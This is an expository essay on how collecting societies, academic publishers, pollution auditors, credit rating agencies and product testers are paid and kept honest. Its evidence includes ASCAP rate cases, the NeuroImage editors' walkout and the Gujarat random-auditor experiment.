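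Clearing rights for online music is slow and expensive when one licence does not cover everything. A 2012 study by the consultancy KEA, which Towse cites, estimated that a European service offering more than a million songs in several countries might spend up to €260,000 on clearing rights, and that negotiations could take two years. The major record labels and publishers controlled 75 percent of the market and demanded payment in advance. A large company like Apple could afford these costs, but many start-ups could not.

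Towse puts British societies' costs at about 8 to 20 percent and points out that administration takes 25 to 27 percent of premiums in small American health plans. Competition between ASCAP and BMI had not made American licensing cheaper to run than Britain's. A rival agency can offer a star a discount, but it has little reason to want a writer who earns €40 a year. If the stars leave, the remaining members have to share the fixed costs, and the society has fewer hits to bargain with.

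Small writers may therefore be better off in a society that big publishers dominate than in one the big publishers have left. In the worked example, the small writers received €22,500 instead of the €30,000 their plays had earned, but few of them could have obtained even €75 by approaching 500 radio stations themselves. The legal scholar Martin Kretschmer has also defended the societies on grounds of fairness, because collective bargaining gives individual creators their best chance of a reasonable fee. The societies' bargaining power is limited, however, because a large broadcaster such as the BBC can push back.

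### What the law checks

American law mainly protects the buyers of licences. Since 1941 ASCAP and BMI have operated under consent decrees, which are court-enforced settlements with the Justice Department. The decrees require them to license their catalogues to anyone who asks, and if the two sides can't agree on a price, a federal judge sets one. ASCAP and BMI also cannot stop members from making their own deals. Towse notes that societies elsewhere typically require members to hand over their rights exclusively.

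From 2011, large publishers tried to withdraw the online rights to their songs from ASCAP while leaving it the rights for radio and bars, so that they could negotiate separately with companies such as Pandora, an internet radio service. The court ruled that they could not withdraw rights selectively, and then set Pandora's rate in *United States of America v. American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers*. ASCAP proposed using the publishers' direct deals with Pandora as a guide. The judge gave little weight to the higher-priced deals with Sony and Universal, partly because she found troubling coordination between the two publishers and ASCAP. In 2014 she set the rate at 1.85 percent of Pandora's revenue. A year later, another judge in the same court set BMI's rate at 2.5 percent in *United States v. Broadcast Music, Inc* (2015).

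The ruling against selective withdrawal probably helped small writers by keeping the big publishers' hits in the shared catalogue. But when a court holds down the price Pandora pays, it also holds down what every songwriter in ASCAP earns from Pandora. The decrees also protect licence buyers from the society much more than they protect members from one another.

They also cover only two organisations. Four others now license public performances in the United States, and some of these newer rivals charge for catalogues that the two older societies used to include. Venues and broadcasters told the U.S. Copyright Office (2025) that they were paying more for the same music, because the older societies had not cut their fees when writers moved elsewhere. One broadcasters' group said that licensing now meant dealing with four societies instead of three. Songwriters answered that several societies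 give them a choice.

The Copyright Office had opened its inquiry after members of Congress asked whether little-known writers were being paid accurately. It received more than 5,000 comments, over 4,600 of them nearly identical letters from ASCAP songwriters. A group of independent venues cited its own study, which found that performers at small venues had written 94 percent of the songs they played there. The group also said many of these performers belonged to no society. If so, some of the blanket fees from a small club go to writers whose songs nobody played there. The venues want to pay less, so their study needs outside checking, but a blanket fee could easily have this effect. In November 2025 the Office sent Congress a summary of the comments without new policy recommendations. By then four of the societies had committed to putting their catalogue data in one public database, which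 should help licence buyers more than writers trying to check their payments.

The European Union regulates the societies' internal affairs more closely. Its 2014 directive on collective rights management lets rights holders choose a society and withdraw some or all of their rights with no more than six months' notice. Societies must publish an annual transparency report and lists of songs whose owners they cannot find. They may charge no more than their justified costs and must normally pay members within nine months of the end of the financial year.

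The directive is weaker on the problem in the worked example. It lets a society give more votes to members who earn more, provided the rules are fair and proportionate. If the society cannot find a song's owner within three years, its general assembly decides what to do with the money, so the members who gain when owners are not found may control the decision. National governments can set tighter limits. Records from Spain's Congreso de los Diputados show support for preventing votes from being concentrated among a few members.

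Nobody has yet shown clearly how well the directive works. Many governments wrote it into law late, so the European Commission's staff had little experience to judge when they reviewed it in 2021. Spain missed the 2016 deadline by two years. SGAE's reforms came after Spain wrote the directive into law, but CISAC and the big publishers were also pressing for them.

The right to leave is also hard to enforce. Spain's competition authority fined SGAE €2.95 million in 2019 for abusing its dominant position, after complaints that it required members to let it manage all their rights instead of only some. A court cancelled the fine, reasoning that by 2018 SGAE no longer dominated the relevant market for audiovisual works. Santos (2026) reports in *El Supremo anula la sentencia que dejó sin sanción a la SGAE* that the Supreme Court has now overturned that judgment and sent the case back. Unison,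 a private rival that brought the appeal alongside the competition authority, says SGAE is still dominant in music. Nine years after the investigation began, the courts have not decided whether SGAE made it too hard for members to take some of their rights elsewhere.

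## Owning what members cannot leave: scholarly journals

Journals only partly fit the pattern of the other industries. Learned societies set up most of them so that scholars could read and judge one another's work, not to check or bargain with a powerful firm. Many societies later passed their journals to commercial publishers, which then became the powerful firms. A songwriter who leaves a collecting society still owns the songs, but when editors leave a journal, the publisher usually keeps the journal's name and reputation.

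### How a few publishers came to own the leading journals

Before the Second World War, societies published most scholarly journals. By the mid-1990s, commercial publishers accounted for about 40 percent of journal output and societies for 25 percent, according to figures that Larivière, Haustein and Mongeon (2015) cite in *The Oligopoly of Academic Publishers in the Digital Era*. They also measured publishers' shares of the papers in the Web of Science, a selective database of well-cited journals. In the natural and medical sciences, the five largest publishers' share rose from just over 20 percent in 1973 to 53 percent in 2013. In the social sciences and humanities, it rose from under 10 percent to 51 percent.

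The large publishers started new journals and bought existing ones, mostly as journals moved online. Small societies often could not afford to move online, so they sold their journals or signed contracts with a large publisher. Physics publishing stayed less concentrated because physics societies were big enough to run their own journals.

*Scholarly publishing's hidden diversity* (van Bellen, Alperin and Larivière, 2025) found that the top five publishers' share in the Web of Science had reached 59 percent by 2021. In Dimensions, a database that covers several times as many journals, their share had fallen from 65 percent in 1989 to 44 percent. Thousands of small journals have grown up outside the large publishers, many of them run by universities in Latin America and Asia. Scholars therefore have many other places to publish, but the large publishers own more of the journals that evaluators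 count.

### Why nobody leaves alone

Publishers own the journals, but scholars supply the papers and most of the reviewing without pay. The scholars' universities then pay to read the journals, or their funders pay to make the papers free to read.

A journal's title is valuable because it saves other people time. *Academic publishing as a public good* (Crooked Timber, 2026) points out that far more research appears than anyone can read, so readers need something to direct their attention. Hiring committees have the same problem, and many business schools consult lists that grade journals. These lists grade the title rather than its editors, so the grade stays with the owner if the editors leave, according to *Owning What Can Quit* (Cumming, 2026).

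Suppose a field has 100 scholars, who each publish one paper a year in the same journal and pay its $3,000 fee themselves. A paper is worth $100 to its author's career for every scholar who publishes in the same journal, including the author, so each scholar gains $10,000, or $7,000 after the fee. A non-profit publisher then offers an equally good journal for $1,500. If all 100 scholars moved, each would keep $8,500. But a scholar who moved alone would have a paper worth $100 and lose $1,400 after the fee. A scholar would benefit from moving only if at least 43 others moved too.

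Even with a rival charging $1,500, the publisher could raise its fee to almost $10,000 before anyone would gain by leaving on their own. Real authors have even less reason to switch journals for a lower fee, because a university or funder often pays the fee.

Libraries also find it hard to cancel journals. A researcher who needs one paper cannot make do with a cheaper one on a different subject, so journals don't compete on price as most products do. Suppose 1,000 universities each pay a publisher $1 million a year for a bundle of journals. If one cancels, its researchers lose convenient access and the publisher loses a thousandth of its income from the bundle. The researchers will probably keep submitting papers to those journals anyway. The University of Konstanz in Germany cancelled its Elsevier subscriptions in 2014, after prices rose 30 percent in five years, but few universities had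 followed when Larivière and colleagues were writing.

Larger protests have not changed much either. By May 2012, more than 11,000 scientists had joined a boycott of Elsevier, the largest journal publisher, according to *Scientific Utopia* (2012). Elsevier's division had a profit margin of 38.9 percent the following year. The boycotters came from many fields, so perhaps few journals lost enough authors for others to feel safe leaving.

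### Margins, and what publishers do for the money

*Infrastructure Landlords* (2026), an anonymous article from the Open Library of Humanities (OLH), compares the companies' own results, which provide the best recent figures. OLH is a non-profit rival of the large publishers, but anyone can check the numbers against the company reports.

| Publishing division | Revenue in 2025 | Adjusted operating profit | Margin |
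|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier (part of RELX) | £2,714 million | £1,035 million | 38% |
| Taylor & Francis (part of Informa) | £671 million | £246 million | 37% |
| Springer Nature, research division | €1,517 million | €486 million | 32% |

The parent company's margin can be quite different from the division's. Van der Kolk (2026) reports in *How Publishers Extract Money, Labor, and Data from Universities* that RELX, which also sells legal and business information, had a margin of 33.9 percent in 2024. The margin on journals alone could be higher or lower than a division's, because Elsevier's figures include databases and leave out print, and Taylor & Francis also publishes books.

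*The Drain of Scientific Publishing* (Beigel, Brockington and colleagues, 2025) puts the combined profits of Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley and Taylor & Francis from 2019 to 2024 at more than $14 billion. It cites an estimate that academics spent over 130 million unpaid hours reviewing papers in 2020. It calls for universities and funders to take journals back from commercial publishers.

Publishers' defenders say critics overlook much of the work publishers do. Gunther Eysenbach, who founded the journal publisher JMIR Publications, replied to van der Kolk that besides hosting papers and organising reviews, journals select work under a name readers trust, get it into search indexes, preserve it, and correct or retract it when something is wrong. Cumming acknowledges that a journal's owner also carries the financial risk and legal liability.

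Selection costs money even when referees are unpaid. If a journal rejects two papers in three and spends $300 handling each submission, selection costs $900 for every paper it publishes. These costs are probably rising, because submissions to Elsevier and Taylor & Francis grew by more than 20 percent in 2025, and submissions to Springer Nature grew by more than 30 percent.

This work is a good reason for publishing to cost something, but a weaker defence of the margins, which are what remains after publishers have paid for it. Some of that profit is a normal return to investors, and "adjusted" profit leaves out certain costs. Still, margins above 30 percent for many years are what one would expect from owners whose customers cannot easily leave.

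### Open access changed who pays

Open access means anyone can read an article online for free. Its supporters hoped it would weaken publishers' hold on universities. Some open access journals, called diamond journals, charge neither readers nor authors and rely on a university or other sponsor. But the large publishers mostly charge authors a fee, known as an article processing charge, which the journal's owner sets.

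*NeuroImage*, long the leading journal in brain imaging, shows how little say editors may have over fees. Its editors persuaded Elsevier to make it fully open access in 2020. Elsevier set the fee at $3,000 and had raised it to $3,450 by 2022 without consulting them, according to *Imaging Neuroscience opening editorial* (Smith, Bergmann and colleagues, 2023). In June 2022 the editors asked for a fee below $2,000. Elsevier eventually refused, saying that market forces supported the price. It may well have been right about the market, since authors were paying for the journal's name as well as its services.

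Beigel and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest publishers collected nearly $9 billion in author fees between 2019 and 2023. Many universities now pay for reading and publishing in a single contract. Springer Nature's executives told investors that its subscription income typically grew 1 to 2 percent a year, in line with library budgets, and that income from these combined contracts grew 1 to 2 percentage points faster.

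Author fees also give journals a conflict of interest like the one in credit rating. A journal that depends on them earns nothing from a paper it rejects, so it has a financial reason to accept more. A famous journal has a strong reason to stay selective, because authors pay for its reputation, but its publisher can offer to publish rejected papers in another, less selective journal it owns. New publishers that depend on author fees have grown very fast. One of them, MDPI, published almost no articles before 2010 and is now among the five largest publishers. In 2018 editors of its journal *Nutrients* resigned, complaining of pressure to accept more papers, according to a list of mass resignations kept by the website Retraction Watch.

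Subscription journals can face pressure to grow too, because online publishing has removed the limit that printed pages once set.

### When the editors leave together

Editors who resign as a group and start a new journal can solve part of the coordination problem, because authors know that the whole team has moved. More than 40 editors of *NeuroImage* and a companion journal did this in April 2023. They founded *Imaging Neuroscience* with the non-profit MIT Press and set the publication fee at $1,600.

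Nearly three years later both journals were doing well, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *So Is the Essence of a Journal Portable?* (2026). The new one published 444 articles in 2025, more than the 300 MIT Press had expected, and had cut its fee to $1,400. Elsevier said *NeuroImage* was again receiving 2,400 to 3,000 submissions a year and had published 10 percent more papers in 2025 than before the editors left.

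The authors had changed, though. Elsevier reported that 65 percent of submissions to *NeuroImage* came from Asia in 2025, up from 26 percent in 2022, and gave the growth of Asian research and the journal's wider scope as likely reasons. A reader of The Scholarly Kitchen counted the journal's published articles and found that the American share had fallen from 47 to 29 percent. At the new journal, *Imaging Neuroscience*, the American share was 51 percent. Many of the old authors seem to have followed the editors, while the old name kept attracting others. The new journal had no impact factor, a score based on how often other papers cite a journal's articles, and some authors' careers depend on publishing in journals that have one.

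It is too early to say whether *NeuroImage* has lost standing. Elsevier pointed out that its citation score had slipped only from 11.2 to 10.8. Nick Lindsay of MIT Press replied that the later score still covered many articles handled by the old editors. Another reader noted that the journal's impact factor had dropped from 7.4 to 4.5. Either way, the walkout gave authors a cheaper journal, but Elsevier kept its business.

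Cumming studied all 57 resignations on Retraction Watch's list from 2015 to 2026. Open access policy and fees were the most common main cause, in 14 cases, followed by the replacement of an editor in 13. Owners had removed or replaced editors at some point in 19 of the disputes, and none of them backed down after the board resigned. Departing editors or their societies launched or planned a new journal in 25 of the 57.

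Protest may work more often than the 19 refusals suggest, because a list of resignations leaves out publishers that gave in early. In 2018, Wiley planned to appoint new chief editors of the *European Law Journal* without consulting the board, but it agreed to an open competition after the board protested. When the board resigned in 2020 over a new contract, its members wrote that Wiley "own" the journal, and then asked, "Or do they?" Wiley answered that a new editorial team would appoint a new board, according to Retraction Watch's *Entire board of law journal resigns in small act of resistance* (2020).

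A publisher can gain a lot by choosing the editors. In 2014 Elsevier declined to reappoint the founding editor of *Finance Research Letters*, citing a ten-year limit on chief editors. Yet most of the long-serving Elsevier editors Cumming could trace in economics, finance and accounting kept their posts. The incoming editors planned to attract many more submissions, and the journal's output rose almost fourfold compared with similar journals. Cumming estimates that its revenue rose from $0.37 million in 2013 to $1.86 million in 2018. Citations per paper did not change significantly, so this growth may have met real demand from authors. Output had already doubled in the old editor's last year, which makes the effect of replacing the editor harder to measure.

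Cumming knows the case firsthand as one of the three editors Elsevier brought in, and has since had a separate dispute with the company. The resignation figures depend less on one person's account because they come from public sources that others can check.

Editors have a better chance of taking a journal's reputation with them if they can find a new host. In medicine and the life sciences, where non-profit hosts are scarce, a new journal followed only 3 of 19 resignations, compared with 22 of 38 in other fields. *When Editors Revolt* (van Walsum, Matthias and colleagues) identified 39 breakaway journals founded since 1989. Editors had left Elsevier in 13 cases, and none of the new journals joined one of the five biggest publishers. More than half of the breakaways in the natural sciences were in mathematics. Recent ones have mostly chosen the diamond model, helped by organisations such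 as the Open Library of Humanities.

Editors who leave a journal to start a new one don't always succeed. In an older comparison of ten breakaways, reported by Inside Higher Ed, six of the new journals had higher impact factors than the ones their editors had left, and four had lower ones.

### Societies that depend on the publisher

A learned society could in principle organise the move for everyone. The European Economic Association did this when it fell out with Elsevier over the price of the *European Economic Review*. It could not take the title, so it launched a new journal with MIT Press in 2003. By 2010 a British ranking guide graded the new journal above the old one.

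The next test is *Games and Economic Behavior*, a leading journal in game theory. Elsevier declined to renew its chief editor's contract in July 2026, saying it wanted the journal to fit the company's priorities and policies more closely. All the other editors then resigned, along with 58 of the 62 advisory editors. In October the Game Theory Society announced that it was ending its association with the journal and considering starting its own.

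In Cumming's data, boards of publisher-owned journals launched or planned a successor in six of seven cases where the journal was linked to a society, and in 17 of 38 where it was not. Two of those six successors, including the game theorists', had not appeared by October 2026. Without those two, the difference is too small to tell from chance.

But many societies also receive money from publishers. *Scientific Utopia* suggests that publishers pass on a small share of their revenue partly to keep societies dependent on them. Suppose universities pay $1 million a year for a society's journal, the publisher gives the society $200,000 of it, and a non-profit could produce the same journal for $500,000 with nothing left over for the society. Switching to the non-profit would halve what universities pay, but the society's officers would have to find $200,000 elsewhere or cut conferences and student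 grants. Like the union in Galbraith's theory, the society can benefit from the monopoly it might otherwise oppose.

A society that owns its journal can also overrule the editors. In July 2026 the association behind the *Review of Social Economy* renewed its contract with Taylor & Francis, and 41 editors and board members resigned. According to Retraction Watch, they feared the publisher would eventually fund the journal entirely through author fees, which the association denied. Cumming's data include eight boards that resigned from society-owned journals, and only this one planned or launched a successor.

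Independent journals still have to resist offers to buy them. Beigel and colleagues quote the editor of a Latin American geology journal who receives at least one such offer a month, at rising prices. At the University of Dar es Salaam in Tanzania, two of the 25 journals signed contracts with the Dutch publisher Brill in 2024. People there welcomed the contracts as international recognition.

### Selling articles to AI developers

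Publishers have recently begun selling their journal articles to AI companies, which use them to train models or to supply facts for the models' answers. Wiley told investors in March 2026 that it had earned $42 million from AI so far in its financial year. AI is still a small part of its business, which had revenue of $410 million in the latest quarter alone. Wiley also has a five-year agreement to supply journal and review articles to OpenEvidence, which makes an AI search tool for doctors.

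Income from these deals is irregular. Taylor & Francis's revenue grew 4 percent in 2025 excluding one-off data contracts but fell 2 percent including them. Its parent, Informa, has sold Microsoft access to material for training AI, according to van der Kolk. Informa's management told investors that it had not yet made money from its journals this way but was looking for deals on the right terms.

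An author who has signed over the copyright in an article usually cannot veto such a sale, and gets a share of the money only if the contract provides for one. A songwriter in a collecting society at least has a royalty account and a vote, however small. Open access can weaken the publisher's position, because the most permissive licences let anyone reuse an article if they credit the author. But a publisher can still charge for supplying millions of articles in a clean, consistent format. Wiley says it has moved more than 80 percent of its journals to a system designed partly for this.

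RELX, which owns Elsevier, has instead told investors that it does not plan to license its main databases broadly to AI developers and would rather use them in its own products. Universities could then end up paying Elsevier for AI tools built on papers their own researchers wrote and reviewed.

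## Changing who assigns and pays the reviewer

A government can change the rules for a whole industry at once, without the coordination that scholars need to leave a publisher together. The obvious change for reviewers is to stop the firms they review from choosing them or influencing their pay. The best test of this idea took place among factories in Gujarat, a state in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

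In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The state's High Court responded by requiring heavily polluting plants to have a yearly audit. An audit firm visited each plant in three seasons, measured its air and water pollution and sent a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the audit firm.

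The court had tried to keep the auditors independent. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for a false report. But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees, or about $480, for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. For 24,000 rupees, some auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

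The experiment ran through 2009 and 2010 and covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed an audit from a private firm. The researchers picked 233 plants at random and changed four things about their audits. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, whom the plant had to accept. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors.

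Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that hired their own auditors. The legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93 percent of these plants were under the limit and that 73 percent were between 75 and 100 percent of it. The colleges found only 19 percent in that range, and 59 percent over the limit.

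Honest results can cluster just under a limit, since a factory may clean up only as much as the law requires. The repeat readings rule out that explanation here, because the true figures were spread widely on both sides of the limit. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported. An auditor who does not want to pay for measurements can report a figure slightly under the limit for every plant without attracting much attention.

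| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors put at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that the colleges put in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| False passes, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

Across all pollutants, the new system cut false passes by about 80 percent. Auditors who worked for the plants had understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary), and the new system reduced this understatement by about 70 percent. Some false reporting continued, since suspiciously many particulate readings still fell just under the limit.

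Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass at plants the researchers assigned to them than at plants that hired them. This is strong evidence that letting plants hire their own auditors caused most of the false reports. If a few dishonest firms had been responsible, they would have cheated under both systems.

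### Cleaner factories, but only the dirtiest ones

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at those with assigned auditors. J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, puts the reduction at 28 percent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. Neither the change in air pollution nor the rise in the share of readings within the legal limits, from 57 to 60 percent, was statistically significant. The average effect also depends heavily on a few comparison plants with extremely high readings, and it fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings. They argue that the high readings were genuine, because those plants had a record of violations.

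The regulator's penalties probably explain why only the worst polluters cleaned up. When its own inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in less than 10 percent of cases, compared with over 70 percent for readings more than ten times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit were therefore unlikely to be punished even if auditors reported their pollution accurately.

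The researchers also tested more frequent government inspections (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a report to their funder). Retired officials raised inspections at randomly chosen plants from about two a year to about four. In the preliminary results, the regulator cited more of these plants for violations, but their pollution did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

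The new audits cost an estimated $1,300 more per plant, including what plants spent on cleaning up, and the reduction in pollution was worth about $7,300. Duflo and colleagues call these numbers "far from definitive", partly because they had to rely on outside estimates of the harm pollution does.

### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. They also expected the changes to depend on each other. Without rechecks, an auditor can keep the higher fee and still invent the readings or take a bribe from the plant. If rechecks are the only change, plants can still look for a lenient auditor. Random assignment helps little if the fee is too low to pay for measurements.

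Some evidence suggests that the bonus for accuracy mattered by itself. Reported pollution at the plants with assigned auditors rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began at the start of the second year, while reports from the other plants barely changed. But every assigned auditor became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than the main comparison. We cannot tell from the experiment what random assignment would achieve without the other changes.

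A chimney is also easier to recheck than most of the things reviewers judge, because a second team can measure it ten days later and expect a similar figure. But two honest experts may disagree about how many trees loggers would have cut down, or whether a dam needs a safety factor of 1.05 or 1.3. A bonus for matching the second expert would then reward auditors for guessing that expert's opinion. Rechecks would still catch invented data and skipped tests, but they would miss much of what went wrong with the mortgage ratings.

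Duflo and colleagues add that some reviewers need time to learn about a client. A visit to a plant takes a pollution auditor about a day, but an accountant may need months to understand a company's books, so it may make sense to assign accountants for several years. They also warn that if a scheme lasted longer than two years, the staff who recheck audits could start colluding with the auditors.

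About 30 percent of the plants submitted no audit report in a typical year, and the new system did not change that share much. Some had closed or said the rule did not apply to them, but very dirty plants may have chosen to risk a penalty rather than be audited.

### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leaders approved the new design in 2012. The High Court had created the audits and had to agree to any change, which it did in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors at random, so neither the plants nor the officials can choose them. According to J-PAL, plants again pay for their audits, but at a fixed cost that does not depend on what the auditor writes.

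The regulator left out the rechecks. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that four years after the reform, officials were still reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending someone to repeat the measurements. 3ie, which funded the experiment, suggests the reason may be a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later reviewed 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019 on power stations, refineries and other plants. It published its findings in *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat. The audit reports' air pollution figures did not match those from the regulator's inspections and the plants' continuous monitors. Auditors had measured noise only during the day, although the limit is different at night. The public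 could not see any of the reports. The CAG concluded that the "very purpose" of the scheme was defeated.

This does not prove that false passes have returned. Much of the CAG's criticism concerns missing calculations of total emissions, which the experiment did not try to improve, and the CAG did not remeasure the pollution. Without rechecks, the regulator does not know how many passes are false either. J-PAL and 3ie both present Gujarat as a success for evidence-based policy, and the state did act on the study, but it adopted a weaker reform than the one the researchers tested.

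Officials in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar schemes but made no changes, partly because neither state had outside auditors to reassign. National rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment of auditors, but they leave fees to later guidelines and include audits that a company commissions for itself among an auditor's jobs.

Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) quotes a legal expert who fears that the agency running the scheme could become "pliant to industry or government pressures". It also reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at state pollution boards were vacant, so there may be few officials to act on an honest report. In March 2026 the ministry chose the National Productivity Council, a government body, to run the scheme. The council has yet to release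 application forms for auditors, according to its *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*.

### A board to assign rating agencies

The United States nearly adopted assignment for credit ratings after the 2008 crisis. Al Franken, a Democratic senator, proposed an amendment to the financial reform bill that would have stopped banks from choosing who first rated their mortgage securities, CDOs and similar products. He won over a Republican co-sponsor, Roger Wicker, by explaining the idea in a speech on the Senate floor (MinnPost, 2010). The Senate passed the amendment by 64 votes to 35 on 13 May 2010 (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, *Amendment Ending Credit Rating Conflicts of Interests Passes Senate*, 2010).

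The amendment gave the SEC 180 days to set up a Credit Rating Agency Board, with investors holding most of the seats (Rooney, 2010, *Senate moves to curb ratings agency conflicts*). The board would have considered assigning agencies by lottery or rota, and Vote Smart's *Credit Rating Agency Board* notes that issuers could not have asked for a particular agency. The issuer would still have paid the fee and could have bought further ratings from agencies of its choice. But it could not have hidden the assigned rating, so shopping for a favourable one would have been much less useful.

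A plain lottery removes the reward for leniency, but it also removes any reward for accuracy. If three agencies share 300 deals a year, each gets about 100, however good or bad its work is. Franken's board could have given more deals to agencies with better records. If it had given the most accurate agency half the deals, that agency would have received 50 more a year than under the lottery. But the board would have needed a way to judge accuracy quickly, and the mortgage securities of 2005 looked sound until house prices fell.

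Opponents argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve their models, and that their ratings would become more alike. One opponent quoted in ThinkAdvisor (2010) added that investors might think the government endorsed a rating if a public body had chosen the agency. This objection was serious because the same bill required regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules so that investors would rely on them less.

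Senate and House negotiators dropped the amendment. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, instead required the SEC to study the idea and then create an assignment system as it judged necessary or appropriate. The SEC could therefore legally decide not to create one.

The SEC published its study in December 2012. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, the study considered an assignment system like Franken's, a different way of paying for ratings, and changes to an existing rule that makes banks share their data with agencies they have not hired, so that those agencies can publish ratings too. Few had published such ratings, since nobody paid them to. The SEC chose none of the three options and recommended a roundtable, which it held in May 2013. It never wrote an assignment rule, but in 2014 it barred agencies' sales staff from taking part in rating decisions.

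No published finding shows that assignment would have failed. The law made it optional, the rating agencies opposed it, and few banks were selling new mortgage securities by then, so the problem probably seemed less urgent. Regulators also had a milder remedy in place. Duflo and colleagues mention a 2008 agreement in which New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the rating agencies to require payment up front. This makes it harder for a bank to pay an agency only if it gives the rating the bank wants, but the bank can still take its next deal to a more generous agency.

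Franken's plan was closer to the system Gujarat adopted in 2015 than to the one the researchers tested. It included independent assignment and a fee that did not depend on the rating, but no quick recheck of each agency's work. Investors on the board would often have cared about accuracy, but some investors, including some in private credit, want high ratings, so the choice of board members would have mattered a great deal.

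### When insurers pay

A reviewer has better incentives if whoever pays for the review loses money when the verdict is wrong. Fire insurers were in this position in the 1890s, when electric lighting was spreading through American cities and poor wiring was starting fires. In 1893 William Henry Merrill, an electrical inspector for Boston's fire insurers, went to Chicago to inspect the wiring at the World's Fair. He stayed, and in 1894 he opened a small laboratory there with insurers' backing. It became Underwriters' Laboratories, or UL ("underwriter" is another word for insurer).

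Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 homes that use a certain lamp, and the lamp starts a fire in one home in 1,000 each year. If each fire costs the insurer $5,000, it loses $50,000 a year, so it would pay $2,000 to find out that the lamp is dangerous. The lamp's maker would lose sales if the danger were discovered. Insurers can also act on a bad result by charging more or refusing cover, which gives makers a reason to fix their products.

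Insurers had another advantage over ordinary buyers. Any insurer could benefit from a test that another had paid for, but insurers already belonged to associations that could share the cost.

Insurers funded UL at first, but its mark became valuable to manufacturers, whose fees gradually replaced the insurers' money. Manufacturers have paid UL for most of its history and it has kept a good reputation, so its success is evidence for both arrangements. For decades manufacturers had few other laboratories to turn to, and insurers and local building inspectors kept checking for the mark, and both conditions may have protected UL. It now has more competition, because American workplace safety officials have recognised rival laboratories since 1988, and its testing business has had outside shareholders since it went public in 2024.

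Insurers have a financial incentive to prevent only the losses they cover. If a policy pays at most $1 million, an accident that does $10 million of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $1 million. An insurer can also respond to a known danger by raising its prices. Insurance works best as a check on frequent, measurable accidents such as house fires, because insurers can compare claims for products that passed review with claims for products that failed. They learn much less about a disaster that happens once in 50 years. Also, not every insurer wants a strict reviewer, since those that buy private debt may gain from generous ratings.

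### When readers pay

Readers want accurate reviews, but they also have a reason to let somebody else pay. Suppose a review costs $50,000 to produce and is worth $100 each to 1,000 readers. It is worth $100,000 in total, so someone should produce it. But if 600 of them read a colleague's copy, the reviewer can collect at most $40,000 from the other 400, which is less than the review costs, and will not produce it. Fast photocopiers may have hurt the rating agencies' subscription business in this way, and files are far easier to share.

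Subscriber payment also conflicts with what regulators usually want from a review. A safety warning does the most good if everyone sees it, but if it is free, nobody needs to subscribe. Charging for it funds the reviewer but leaves people who cannot afford the subscription without the warning's protection.

Large subscribers cause a different problem. If ten funds provide 90 percent of an agency's income and three of them own a company's bonds, the agency risks losing important customers when it downgrades the company. This fits the finding that agencies paid by investors tend to favour their clients' existing positions. An investor-paid agency can still be a useful check on one that issuers pay. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of the ratings that one agency of each type gave the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

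Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that has tested household products since 1936, shows that having readers pay for reviews can work. It takes no advertising and buys the products it tests from ordinary shops. Most of its income comes from many subscribers and donors, so few of them could influence a verdict by threatening to leave. A reader who borrows a friend's copy to choose a washing machine may still subscribe later to choose a car.

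Anyone can buy a washing machine and take it apart, so a reviewer can test one without the maker's cooperation. But a reviewer of dams or private loans needs the owner to let them in or hand over the data, whoever pays for the review.

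## Inspection, liability and attentive users

Firms will probably keep paying most of the reviewers who check them, because assigning reviewers to firms usually requires a new law, and insurers and readers will pay for only some kinds of review. A reviewer that depends on its client for money may still be careful if an inspector could check its work, if the people it misleads could sue, or if buyers would stop trusting its seal.

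The best-studied inspectors check the accountants who audit American public companies. Congress created their agency in 2002, after Enron collapsed.

### What went wrong at Andersen

Arthur Andersen had audited Enron for 16 years when the company went bankrupt. Enron paid it $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. The $52 million was about half of one percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so Andersen had far more to lose from a scandal than from losing Enron as a client. But the partner in charge of the Enron audit had built his career on that account, and losing it would have hurt him much more than the average Andersen partner.

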